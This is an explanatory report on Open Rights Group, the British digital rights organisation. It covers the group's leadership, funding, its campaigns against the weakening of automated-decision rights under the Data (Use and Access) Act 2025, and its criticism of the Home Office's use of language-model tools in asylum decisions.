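# Open Rights Group: its leadership and its positions on AI regulation in Britain

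## Who runs Open Rights Group and how it came to work on AI

Open Rights Group (ORG) is a British organisation that campaigns for privacy and free speech online. A group of technologists, writers and activists founded it in 2005, and Jim Killock has run it as executive director since January 2009. It is a non-profit company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders and puts any surplus back into its work. It has about eleven staff. Charitable foundations provide most of its money, and individual supporters provide most of the rest.

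ORG wants Parliament to ban some uses of AI, including software that is supposed to predict crime, and to protect people from serious decisions that no human has really made. Its staff reached these demands through data protection law, the rules on what organisations may do with information about people, which they had worked on for years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. As a result, they focus on asylum files, police databases, benefit claims and advertising far more than on the catastrophic risks that much of the AI safety field studies.

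### Founding and leadership

The idea for ORG came out of a panel discussion at the Open Tech conference in July 2005. Danny O'Brien, a journalist, then pledged online to give five pounds a month to a British digital rights organisation if 1,000 other people would too. By 29 November, 1,000 people had joined him. Suw Charman became the first executive director, and on her blog, Chocolate and Vodka (2007), she listed the early campaigns on data retention, longer copyright terms, software locks on copying, and electronic voting.

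Charman moved to the board in January 2007, and Becky Hogge, from the website openDemocracy, replaced her. In Open Rights Group's *Announcement* (2006), Charman called Hogge "our first full-time member of staff". Two years later Hogge handed over to Killock, who had run external communications for the Green Party. In *Welcome to Jim Killock, ORG’s next Executive Director*, ORG introduced him as a leading figure in the campaign that made Caroline Lucas the Greens' first party leader, and credited him with keeping British census data away from the American arms company Lockheed Martin. His official ORG biography, *Jim Killock*, is worded more carefully, and implies that Lockheed Martin did get a census contract but could not handle the data under it.

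At ORG, Killock first fought the "three strikes" proposals, under which internet users could lose their connection after repeated accusations of illegal downloading. Parliament still passed the Digital Economy Act in April 2010. He also campaigned against mass state surveillance of the internet and against Phorm, a company that planned to track people's browsing through their internet providers to sell advertising. These campaigns all concerned systems that monitor large numbers of people and act on what they detect, often before anyone has proved anything. ORG now makes much the same complaint about AI in policing and welfare.

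### Money, supporters and the board

Open Rights Group's *Annual Report 1 November 2023 to the 31 December 2024* (2026) contains the latest accounts on its website, which cover fourteen months because ORG was moving its financial year. Income was £847,119, equivalent to about £726,000 a year, slightly less than the £737,505 it received in the previous twelve months. Grants came to £586,163, or 69 per cent of the total, and more than half of that came from two funders, the Open Society Foundations and the Oak Foundation. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google on privacy, gave just under £20,000. Supporters gave £188,899.

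ORG spent £844,393, of which £605,182 went on salaries. Its accumulated fund of £145,788 would cover about two months of spending, so it depends heavily on a few foundations renewing their grants. The accounts are unaudited, which the law allows for a company of this size.

Published figures for ORG's following differ by a factor of more than ten because they count different people. ORG told Ethical Consumer, a British magazine, some time after September 2018 that it had over 3,000 active supporters. It claimed over 20,000 "members and supporters" in a recruitment notice, *Board Member/Director* (2021), and over 43,000 in its *Report and Accounts Year Ended 31 October 2023* (2025). The largest figure is close to the size of ORG's email list, which had more than 40,000 contacts in mid-2024, and probably measures much the same thing.

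Far fewer people pay. If the average gift were still the five pounds a month of the original pledge, the supporter donations in the latest accounts would come from about 2,700 regular donors, or fewer if the average were higher. Only members can vote for the board, and 238 did so in the most recent election. A December 2024 petition on the right to challenge automated decisions, one of ORG's central AI causes, drew a little over 1,300 signatures.

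Directors are unpaid and meet four times a year. They guide ORG's strategy and oversee how the staff carry it out, and a subcommittee oversees finance, risk and compliance. Terms usually last three years. According to the 2021 recruitment notice, members elect three directors, the Advisory Council elects three, and the board appoints three more to fill gaps in its skills. The Advisory Council is a large unpaid group of technologists, lawyers, academics and campaigners who also advise on policy. Because the board meets only quarterly, Killock and his staff work out the detail of ORG's positions on AI.

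Open Rights Group's (ORG's) annual report for 2024 names nine directors, including Anna Fielder, a former chair of Privacy International, and Luisa Porritt, a Liberal Democrat politician and former member of the European Parliament. *Board Election Results*, which ORG published in March 2026, reports that members re-elected two sitting directors in the 2025 election: Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering at University College London, and Melanie Dymond Harper, a cryptography specialist. Ed Bridges, a newcomer, narrowly beat Stefan Magdalinski, one of ORG's founders, to the third seat. Bridges told voters in ORG's *ORG Board Election 2025* that he had taken South Wales Police to the Court of Appeal over facial recognition, an AI technology, and won.

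### From data protection to AI

The UK GDPR is Britain's main data protection law, which the country kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended. An organisation needs a legal ground to collect, store or use information about an identifiable person. One ground is consent. Another, "legitimate interests", lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person. Organisations must also tell people what they do with their data. People can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, object to its use. Stricter conditions apply to "special category" data, such as health, ethnicity, religion, or biometrics used to identify someone.

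The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces these rules. Anyone can complain to it, and it can investigate, issue a reprimand, order an organisation to stop, or impose a fine. ORG often uses the ICO and often criticises it, mainly for enforcing too little. When the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, announced his resignation in June 2026, ORG asked the government for a successor "with teeth".

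Britain has no general statute on AI. A person who thinks an AI system has treated them unlawfully must rely on data protection law, equality law, human rights law or the rules of a particular sector. Data protection law covers many uses of AI, because a model trained on people's posts or a program that scores their benefit claims uses personal data. Open Rights Group, a small organisation that already knew the UK GDPR well, could therefore apply that knowledge to AI from the start.

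Killock's best-known complaint shows how the group's earlier work led to its work on AI. In September 2018 he joined Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave and Michael Veale of University College London in complaining to European data protection authorities about advertising auctions. When someone opens a web page with space for a targeted advert, software sends out a "bid request" that describes the visitor. The request can include location, browsing habits and other details that tracking cookies have gathered. Hundreds of companies may receive it and bid in the moment before the advert appears. The three argued that the auctions broke the law by broadcasting people's details without proper protection. They directed the complaint at Google and at IAB Europe, a trade body for online advertising.

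ORG, which had brought the complaint, said in its account of the year to October 2023 that the ICO's dealings with the industry had made matters worse, and that advertisers were moving to new tracking methods that did not fix the original problem. In February 2024 it complained to the ICO about LiveRamp, a data broker, and supported a matching complaint in France, so that anyone could test its view of the ICO by comparing how the two regulators handled the same facts.

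ORG began working on AI under that name at about this time. In December 2022 its staff took part in a workshop on AI held by the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. In autumn 2023 ORG organised a joint letter with the Trades Union Congress and the campaign group Connected by Data, criticising the government's approach to AI safety and its closed-door AI Safety Summit. ORG later wrote that a speech by Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, reflected the letter's contents, but the similarity does not show that the letter influenced her.

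In 2024 the argument about consent moved from advertising to the training of AI models. Meta told British users of Facebook and Instagram that it would use their information to develop AI, citing legitimate interests as its legal ground. Users could object, but Meta did not promise to honour every objection. In July, five ORG staff members who used Meta's services complained to the ICO and asked for a binding order to stop the processing unless people had opted in. The ICO did not issue one, and Meta resumed in September after making it simpler to object and allowing more time to do so. The ICO let it proceed but said it had "not provided regulatory approval".

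### The staff who make the case, and their methods

Mariano delli Santi, ORG's Legal and Policy Officer, handles most of its legal argument about AI. According to his ORG staff profile, he works on litigation and political advocacy, focusing on data protection, AI and the growing gap between British and EU rules. He has also sat on a group that advised the government on privacy and inclusion in One Login, its sign-in system for public services.

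Sara Alsherif manages the Migrant Digital Justice Programme (Open Rights Group, *Sara Alsherif*). ORG has worked on migration since 2020, and by the end of 2024 it had nearly 50 partner organisations in the field, some of them concerned with AI in Home Office decisions. James Baker leads its work on large platforms. By February 2026 ORG was calling him Big Tech Programme Manager (Open Rights Group, *News*), though his profile still gives an older title, Campaigns and Grassroots Activism Manager (Open Rights Group, *James Baker*). He previously ran campaigns for NO2ID, which opposed the identity cards of the 2000s.

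Staff at Open Rights Group (ORG) write much of their work for Parliament. They write briefings before debates, and MPs from three parties quoted one briefing four times when the Commons debated the Data Protection and Digital Information (DPDI) Bill in 2023. They also draft amendments for sympathetic members to table, as the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones did in late 2024. For *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), they found a Labour, a Liberal Democrat and a Green MP to write forewords to a report on AI in government. ORG sometimes pays for a legal opinion, a lawyer's written view of whether a practice is lawful, and in March 2026 it published one on AI in asylum cases. Joint letters cost the least, and ORG signs many of them. It goes to court much less often, and spent £17,317 on strategic litigation in the fourteen months to the end of 2024, about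 two per cent of its spending.

ORG's clearest court victory concerned the "immigration exemption" in the Data Protection Act 2018, which allowed the Home Office to withhold people's data rights where honouring them might harm immigration control. A migrant who asked for their own file could receive only part of it, or nothing, and so have no way of finding an error in it. ORG has said that the Home Office used the exemption to deny access in 66 per cent of requests. It challenged the rule together with the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, and raised over £33,000 from the public for the case, according to Open Rights Group's *Who We Are*.

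The Court of Appeal ruled for them in 2021, finding that the exemption did not meet the UK GDPR's conditions for restricting people's rights. The government changed the rule, but the campaigners went back to court and won in the Court of Appeal again in December 2023. The judges gave ministers three months to write the safeguards into legislation, where Parliament could examine them.

The exemption survived, and the Home Office could still withhold files. ORG accepted that the new version answered the court's concerns but complained that ministers had still not engaged with its wider arguments. The Home Office had to rewrite the rule twice, which is good evidence that a small organisation can force such changes.

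### Five prime ministers

Britain has changed prime minister often while ORG has campaigned on AI. Boris Johnson, a Conservative, announced his resignation in July 2022. Liz Truss succeeded him for a few weeks, followed by Rishi Sunak, who held office until Labour won the July 2024 general election under Keir Starmer. Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026. The Conservatives' data protection reform, the DPDI Bill, fell when the 2024 election came, but Labour passed its own version, the Data (Use and Access) Act, in 2025.

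In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's programme, Labour promised binding rules for what delli Santi, writing for Open Rights Group, quoted as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". No AI law followed. Such a law would have missed much of what ORG campaigns about, because a police force or benefits office that uses a simple scoring program is not developing a powerful model. In its September 2026 petition, *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, ORG blamed Starmer for giving in to the technology companies and asked Burnham and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, to legislate.

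In March 2023, when Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester, ORG joined other groups in asking him to investigate police practices after the conviction of ten young Black men. In July 2026, almost as soon as he became prime minister, ORG signed a letter to him about the economy's dependence on Big Tech, published by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2026). On 1 December, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) pressed him to base the regulation of AI on human rights.

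## The right to refuse a decision made only by a machine

Until the DUA Act, British data protection law gave people a right not to have software alone make serious decisions about them. ORG spent more than two years trying to keep and extend that right. It lost, although the Act still bans most such decisions when they use special category data and gives people ways to challenge the rest.

### Article 22 and its replacement

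The old right, in Article 22 of the UK GDPR, covered any decision that software made with no human involved, if the decision had a legal effect on the person or affected them about as seriously. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* gives online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples.

An organisation could make such a decision only if it needed to do so for a contract with the person, if the law authorised it, or if the person had given explicit consent. For special category data, it needed explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Even where an exception applied, the person could ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

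Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this with four articles, 22A to 22D. The ban no longer covers ordinary data. Organisations need only one of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, such as legitimate interests, and the safeguards in Article 22C. These require an organisation to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome.

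Article 22B keeps the ban for decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data. The ban does not apply if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Article 22B also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime that does not require an organisation to weigh its reasons against the person's interests.

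Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying that test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State add detail by regulations, which both Houses must approve. Ministers can require extra safeguards, but they cannot use that power to amend Article 22C. They can also declare that a type of decision has meaningful human involvement, which would take it outside Articles 22B and 22C. When the bill appeared, ORG warned in *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public from AI* that ministers could exempt automated systems from safeguards. The enacted text largely supports the warning, though an exempted system would still have to follow the rest of data protection law.

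The Act makes similar rules for the police, but a force can withhold all four safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

### One job application under both laws

Suppose a warehouse company uses software to score job applications. The software rejects a woman because of gaps in her work history, and nobody at the company reads her application.

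Under the old Article 22, the company broke the law unless it could rely on an exception. No statute required it to use the software. It could have asked for her explicit consent, but she would have had to be free to refuse, so the company would have had to offer her another way to apply. Its best argument would probably have been that it had too many applicants to hire anyone without automatic rejections, and the ICO expected organisations to demonstrate that such a step was necessary. If the argument failed, a person had to make the decision.

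Under the new articles, the company can let the software reject her. It must tell her about the decision, and someone must look at her case if she asks, but the rejection stands if she does nothing.

Suppose the form also asked about back trouble, and the software counted her answer against her. Her answer is health data, and Article 22B covers decisions based even partly on such data, so the ban applies to the whole decision. The company would need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest, which a private firm filling warehouse jobs would struggle to show, so she has close to the same protection as before.

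An employer who looked up these rules on the ICO's page about automated decisions could easily get them wrong. The ICO dates the Act to 2026, but it received royal assent on 19 June 2025, as delli Santi correctly records in *UK adequacy decision*, an article for EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The ICO also states that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force, but then explains the old Article 22, with its three exceptions, as if it still applied.

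### From the "Data Grab Bill" to the DUA Act

The Conservatives first proposed the change in the DPDI Bill, which Open Rights Group called the "Data Grab Bill" in briefings of April and May 2023. Some MPs instead proposed new rights for "decision subjects", meaning anyone subject to an automated decision, according to the record of a Commons committee that May, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2023). Those amendments were lost when the bill fell.

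Labour introduced its own bill on 23 October 2024. In delli Santi's *Briefing* (2025), written for MPs, ORG welcomed the removal of several Conservative proposals: a narrower definition of personal data, a lower threshold for refusing people's requests, a power for ministers to set the regulator's strategic priorities, and the abolition of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of those technologies. But Labour kept the replacement of Article 22 and broad powers for ministers to change data protection law by regulations.

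On 6 December 2024 ORG, 18 other organisations and 34 individuals wrote to Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, asking him to re-examine the clauses on automated decisions (Open Rights Group, 2024). They accepted that AI had benefits but argued that it needed public trust, which depended on people being able to hold someone accountable for mistakes. The signatories included Amnesty International UK, Privacy International, Public Law Project, a national officer of the Communication Workers Union and many legal academics.

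ORG also backed many amendments from Lord Clement-Jones, which delli Santi's *DUA Bill* (2024) explains. Most concerned the regulator and ministers' powers. They would have removed new duties on the regulator to consider innovation and competition, let a parliamentary committee choose its non-executive members instead of ministers, and stopped ministers from creating, by regulation, new legal grounds for using data. Parliament passed the Act without these changes.

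Peers also failed to improve the clause on automated decisions. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, Clement-Jones told the Lords that the bill made individuals responsible for enforcing their rights, and that companies should instead have to justify automation. Another peer described two further amendments in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. One would have given everyone a free, personalised, plain-language explanation of any automated decision about them. The other would have required human reviewers to have the training and authority to overturn the software's decisions, but Article 22C contains neither requirement.

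### ORG's case for the old right

ORG's argument starts from the claim that Article 22 worked. In his 2025 briefing, delli Santi called it a "highly effective right" and cited Dutch and EU rulings. In the Netherlands, drivers for the ride companies Uber and Ola had used it to challenge automated dismissals and pay deductions. In the SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

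These rulings are good evidence that a right of this kind can help people, but neither came from a British court. Both date from 2023. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), British courts must follow EU case law on this inherited legislation only if it predates the end of the Brexit transition period in December 2020. The Dutch case has a British link, because some of the drivers worked in Britain and sued where the companies controlled their data, but ORG cited no British ruling in which Article 22 had protected someone.

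Open Rights Group's British examples are weaker. Its press release *Letter to Peter Kyle* mentions the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people. Human prosecutors brought those cases, so Article 22 would not have stopped them. Delli Santi's briefing cites a benefits algorithm that wrongly flagged 200,000 people for possible fraud or error. If officials then investigated, as they normally do after a flag, the decision was probably not solely automated either.

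ORG's next claim, that the reform removes the right in most cases, is correct. The European Commission reads the new articles the same way, noting that the general ban does not apply to decisions made with ordinary data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, saw the reform as a move from restricting automated decisions to permitting them with safeguards, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The EDPB adopts two opinions on the Commission's draft decisions*.

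But ORG sometimes exaggerates what people have lost. Delli Santi wrote that Article 22 was "not an absolute prohibition" and listed its exceptions, then contradicted himself two pages later by calling the right "unconditional". He was comparing Article 22 with the right to object to the use of one's data, and probably meant that an organisation could not override Article 22 just by arguing that its own interests mattered more. That is a fair point, but a company did not need the person's agreement if it could show that automation was necessary for a contract.

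The letter to Kyle contains a more serious error. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams, an algorithm helped to set A-level grades, and many pupils received lower results than their teachers had expected. The signatories wrote that an individual could challenge such a decision under the old law but not under the new one. But Article 22C requires an organisation that makes a significant decision by software alone to let the person contest it. The reform instead affects whether the grading body needs an exception before it can use the algorithm at all. Even under the old law the pupils' case was uncertain, since teachers had ranked their pupils and the exam boards could have argued that humans were involved.

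ORG makes a stronger argument when it says that the safeguards shift the work to the individual. The rejected warehouse applicant has to notice the information about the decision, work out what it means, and write to a company that has already turned her down. Many people will not do this, especially those with the least time or confidence. Under the old Article 22, the company had to justify using the software before it used it on anyone.

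### The government's replies

The government gave ORG three answers at a ministerial roundtable, according to delli Santi. One was that the change would help AI spread through the economy. He replied that weak safeguards would expose people to unfair decisions, which would damage trust and slow adoption in the long run. He offered no evidence for this. The government's claim is more plausible in the short term, because a company that no longer needs an exception has one less reason to avoid automation, though removing that obstacle does not improve the decisions.

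Ministers also said that the new articles made it clearer when safeguards applied. Delli Santi answered that they added no clarity, which goes too far, because Article 22A defines a solely automated decision and the old Article 22 did not. But the word "meaningful" in the definition is open to dispute, and ministers can change how it applies.

The last answer was that people could still opt out through the right to object. As delli Santi pointed out, an organisation can override an objection. The right also does not apply where the organisation relies on a contract or consent. He was wrong, though, to write that objectors must prove their rights prevail. They must give reasons connected with their own situation, and the organisation must then show compelling grounds to continue.

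In the Lords, the minister defended the clause by saying it would ensure meaningful human involvement, with "people's futures" not "being decided by an automated machine", according to Computer Weekly. But for ordinary data, the Act lets a machine decide, and a human need not review the decision unless the person affected asks. The minister also promised that the ICO would update its guidance on human review.

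### Decisions that are only partly automated

In delli Santi's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024), a November briefing for peers, ORG asked Parliament to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions, where software scores, ranks or recommends and a person makes the final choice. Delli Santi noted that the ICO had recommended this in 2021.

The demand is reasonable. If a rule covers only decisions made without a human, an organisation can avoid it by adding one. A recruiter who sees a red mark beside a name and has thirty seconds to decide may follow the software nearly every time. The test of meaningful human involvement should catch the worst cases, but outsiders can rarely see how long the recruiter spent or how often they disagreed with the software. ORG makes the same complaint about the Home Office's asylum tools, where a caseworker makes the decision.

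Most large organisations use software somewhere in their decisions, so a right to refuse any decision involving it could cover a bank manager who looks at a credit score or a doctor who uses a risk calculator. ORG's briefing contains no draft wording that would distinguish these cases from the recruiter with the red mark. A narrower right, perhaps to an explanation and a fresh review whenever software had strongly influenced a serious decision, would address much of ORG's concern and cost organisations far less.

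### Complaints to the ICO

The regulator matters more if individuals have to enforce their own rights, and ORG thinks the ICO does far too little. Delli Santi's *DUA Bill* (2025), written as evidence for a Commons committee, reports that the ICO received over 40,000 complaints in 2021–22. It issued four fines under the UK GDPR that year, worth £633,000 in total, and no enforcement notices, which are orders to comply. In 2023–24 it issued one fine and two enforcement notices against public bodies, but 28 reprimands, which have no legal force. It reprimanded the Home Office three times in 2022 and again in 2024. One of the 2022 reprimands was for more than 22,000 late replies to people who had asked for their own data.

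Open Rights Group's *DUA Bill amendments HoC report stage* cites a freedom of information request showing that in 2024 the ICO took "regulatory action" on one of 25,582 complaints, or about 0.004 per cent. The figure probably understates how often complaining helps, since the ICO can settle a dispute without formal action, for example by telling a company to answer a request. It still suggests that an organisation has little reason to fear a penalty after a single complaint.

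People also have little recourse if the ICO drops their case. They can ask a tribunal to examine how the ICO handled the complaint, but not whether it reached the right answer. Killock and Michael Veale brought one of the 2021 cases that confirmed this limit. But companies can challenge the ICO's enforcement notices and fines on their merits. The credit agency Experian and the facial recognition company Clearview AI both challenged ICO notices this way. ORG therefore supported an amendment from the Green MP Siân Berry that would have let people appeal when the ICO dropped a complaint. The government had resisted similar amendments in the Lords, arguing that the tribunal lacked the competence to hear such cases. That is hard to accept when the tribunal already decides them for companies. Parliament did not adopt Berry's amendment.

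In its 2024 complaint about Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts, ORG alleged breaches of more than ten provisions of the UK GDPR, including the rules on transparency, special category data and erasure (Open Rights Group, 2024). It objected in particular that Meta had not defined the "artificial intelligence technology" it was collecting the data for. In *ICO fails UK Meta users and allows social media giant to resume*, ORG argued that the plan affected over 50 million people, and that users who missed the chance to object might never get their data out of a trained model.

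The ICO replied ten weeks after the complaint. In *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI*, the ICO's head of public affairs, O'Callaghan (2024), wrote that it had "taken note" of the complaint. He said the ICO was confident in its approach because Meta had already changed its plans at the ICO's request, and that Meta was responsible for complying with the law. He offered a meeting but did not answer the main question of whether Meta could lawfully rely on legitimate interests.

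The ICO did win a change for users, and it may have judged that negotiating was quicker than issuing an order that Meta could fight in court. But the five complainants never received a ruling. ORG contrasted this with the EU, where Meta's plans were then still on hold. Meta began training on European users' public posts in May 2025.

ORG then tried to settle the question through legislation. In his evidence to the Commons committee, delli Santi proposed that a company should be able to use legitimate interests as its ground for developing an AI model only if it released the datasets, code and parameters for anyone to use. A company that published only the finished model would still have needed consent. The Act contains no such rule. ORG has not given up on the regulator. In July 2026 a coalition of 20 groups and experts wrote to the MP Chi Onwurah asking for an investigation into the ICO,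 this time over digital visas.

### The warning about European data

ORG also made an economic argument. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose protection it considers "essentially equivalent" to its own. The European Commission makes this finding in an "adequacy decision", and Britain received one in 2021. Delli Santi warned MPs that the bill could lead the EU's Court of Justice to strike the decision down, which would cost British businesses between £1 billion and £1.6 billion, according to the New Economics Foundation, a think tank.

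The European Commission published a draft renewal of the UK's data adequacy status in July 2025. EDRi's *UK data adequacy under scrutiny* reports that ORG, EDRi and Privacy International urged the Commission not to go ahead without reform. ORG's 12-point summary of its objections, *Draft UK adequacy decision*, concentrated on ministers' powers and the regulator's independence. It mentioned automated decisions only as one of the areas that ministers could change further, although ORG had put them first in its briefing to MPs.

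On 19 December 2025 the European Commission renewed its decision that Britain protects data adequately, a standard that does not require another country to copy EU rules exactly. The Commission had examined the new articles and noted the ban for special category data and the safeguards for everything else.

ORG's earlier work helped Britain here. The 2021 decision excluded data used for immigration control and, according to a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), cited ORG's case against the immigration exemption. The European Commission lifted the exclusion in 2025 because of the safeguards that ORG's court victories had produced.

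The renewal counts against ORG's view that the reform had put adequacy in serious danger, but it does not disprove ORG's warning about the courts. The Court of Justice has twice struck down the European Commission's adequacy decisions for the United States. The Commission added a section on monitoring that lets it ask Britain to change its law, then suspend the decision if Britain has not done so within three months. In February 2026 delli Santi called the outcome a "mixed bag" in EDRi's article. He welcomed the monitoring but argued that the Commission had underestimated how far ministers could change the law through regulations. The renewed decision lasts until 27 December 2031, and the Commission will review how it is working after four years.

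## Human oversight and openness when government uses AI

A Home Office official decides each asylum claim in Britain, so the new rules on solely automated decisions probably do not apply. But the official may now work from text written by one of two language model tools, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) and Asylum Policy Search (APS). ORG uses these tools as its main example of why having an official make the final decision does not protect people enough.

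### What the two tools do

People who claim asylum must have a well-founded fear of persecution. An official first decides whether the claimant probably has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and is genuinely afraid. The official then decides whether persecution is reasonably likely if the claimant returns to their home country. Both decisions depend on the claimant's interview and on conditions in that country, and the official must consider every material fact about both.

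ACS uses a large language model, which generates text by predicting likely words, to turn the interview transcript into a short summary. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The official, who may not have conducted the interview, uses the summary to learn about the case or recall it. In the pilot, the summaries did not include references to the transcript.

With APS, an official types a question about a country into a chat window, and the tool searches the Home Office's country policy notes and writes an answer. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing by Open Rights Group, both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The briefing dates the full launch of APS to July 2025 and that of ACS to April 2026. ACS can only have started after 20 April, when the Home Office minister Norris (2026) told Parliament in *Asylum*, a written answer, that it was not yet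 in operation.

ORG objects that both tools write new text. An index would direct the official to the claimant's own words, but ACS rewords them. Suppose a woman says on page 31 that the police questioned her brother about her after she fled. If the model leaves this out, the official reads an account in which nobody is looking for her, and then opens the transcript expecting that story. The official may still notice the passage, but the signature on the decision won't show whether they did. People tend to trust a computer's output too much, and an official with a queue of cases may skim past what the summary omitted.

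*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that ORG published in March 2026, cites research on why such omissions happen. Language models can overlook the middle of a long text, miss what a speaker only implies, and do worse with cultures that English-language sources rarely describe. The studies are general and mostly from 2024, so they suggest what to test for but don't measure how often ACS fails.

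### What the pilots found

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots that ran between May and December 2024. Each pilot compared officials who had the AI tool with officials who did not.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
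| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Users who would keep the tool | 65% | 54% |

ACS cut the time officials spent reviewing a transcript by 32 per cent, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. With APS, officials saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The Home Office warned that the results were only indicative, because officials logged their own times and it had chosen units that were available rather than typical.

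Technical specialists checked every ACS summary before an official saw it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Among surveyed users of the remaining summaries, 23 per cent were not fully confident in the information.

Five per cent of surveyed APS users were not confident in the tool's accuracy. This does not show that APS was more reliable than ACS, because someone with mild doubts could be "not fully confident" without being "not confident". The percentages also represent only about six people and two people. The Home Office gave no measured error rate for APS.

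Reviewers then checked a sample of finished decisions and upheld a similar proportion with and without each tool. The Home Office did not give the sample sizes. In the ACS pilot, the specialists had already removed the faulty summaries they found, so the check provides little evidence of what happens when an official relies on a faulty summary.

### Who catches the errors in routine use

If the ACS results held across 1,000 cases, officials would save about 383 hours and the model would produce 90 faulty summaries. Handling those 90 cases without a summary, as officials did in the pilot, would reduce the saving to about 349 hours, and the specialists' checking time would reduce it further.

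Specialists caught the faulty summaries in the pilot, but it is unclear who does so now. When an MP asked about error rates and validation in April 2026, Norris repeated the pilot figures and described no check for routine use. Open Rights Group found that the only oversight was an inbox for staff feedback, and that caseworkers did not have to check the tools' output against the original material.

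The Home Office says that the tools do not replace any part of the decision. In a freedom of information reply that ORG's lawyers quote, it added that officials must still review the full transcript. ORG's complaint could still be right, since an official can read a transcript without checking the summary against it.

The lawyers suspect that many officials will not read everything, because a tool that summarises documents would save little time if they did. That goes too far, since a summary can help someone read a long document faster. Spending 49 minutes on 50 pages could mean reading them in full or skimming them. The lawyers sensibly ask for an audit trail showing that officials have considered the source material.

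Mistakes also cost money. The lawyers cite a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. Assuming an official's time costs £30 an hour, the 383 hours saved are worth about £11,500, and three extra appeals would cancel the saving.

### What the lawyers concluded

Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote the opinion for ORG. They relied on public information and signed it in February 2026, before ACS was in routine use. Most of their conclusions therefore concern legal risks, and they expected the courts to hear cases on these questions.

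They were firmest about procedural fairness, the common law rule that public bodies must give people a fair chance to put their case. They thought claimants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim, to know how it is used, and to see what the AI wrote. They considered the failure to tell claimants "likely to be unlawful". The argument is persuasive for ACS, because the claimant is the person most likely to notice a missing fact, and a mistake could send them back to persecution. It is weaker for APS, which summarises country information that the Home Office mostly publishes.

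The lawyers also said the Home Office could breach its public law duty to make reasonable inquiries if it has not properly measured the tools' accuracy or considered alternatives. An official who relies on a bad summary, they said, could overlook relevant evidence or base a decision on a factual mistake. They accepted that an official who properly considers all the source material would not overlook evidence in this way, and they saw no sign that officials were letting the software make their decisions.

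The lawyers wrote that using ACS would breach data protection law if the tool summarised personal data inaccurately, if nobody told claimants about it, or if claimants could not see and correct its output. The Home Office has said it will not tell claimants, so on this reasoning it already appears to be in breach. It might rely on the immigration exemption, which ORG twice forced it to rewrite, but the lawyers could not see how that would apply.

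Public bodies also have an equality duty to consider how their policies affect different groups. The lawyers could not be satisfied that the Home Office had met this duty because it had not published its equality assessment. That does not prove a breach, and the Home Office says its assessments show compliance. But it admitted that the ACS pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups.

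Under the government's AI Playbook, departments should keep meaningful human control, choose the right tool and be open with the public. The lawyers concluded that the Home Office was either not following this guidance or giving serious cause for concern. They asked why the Home Office had not considered a labelled index to the transcript, or clearer country notes. Central departments must also list on a public register the algorithmic tools they use in decisions, but neither asylum tool was on it.

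The Playbook is not legislation. The lawyers thought the Home Office probably had no direct legal duty to follow all of it, though a judge could use it to help decide what was fair or reasonable. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has since confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots to explain why. The pilots ended before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but both full launches came afterwards.

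Some of the opinion's criticisms rest on misreadings of the evaluation. The lawyers wrote that there was no explanation of how the Home Office had measured the 9 per cent error rate, but did not mention that specialists had checked every summary and removed the faulty ones. They also assumed that APS, like ACS, gave no references, although pilot users reported that it provided sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of queries. ORG then overstated the opinion in its June briefing, writing that the lawyers had found the tools themselves "likely unlawful".

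### Why the automated decision rules may not help

Asylum interviews contain a lot of special category data, so the Home Office would need an exception to the ban in Article 22B if software alone decided asylum claims. Because an official decides them, the ban and the safeguards in Article 22C probably do not apply.

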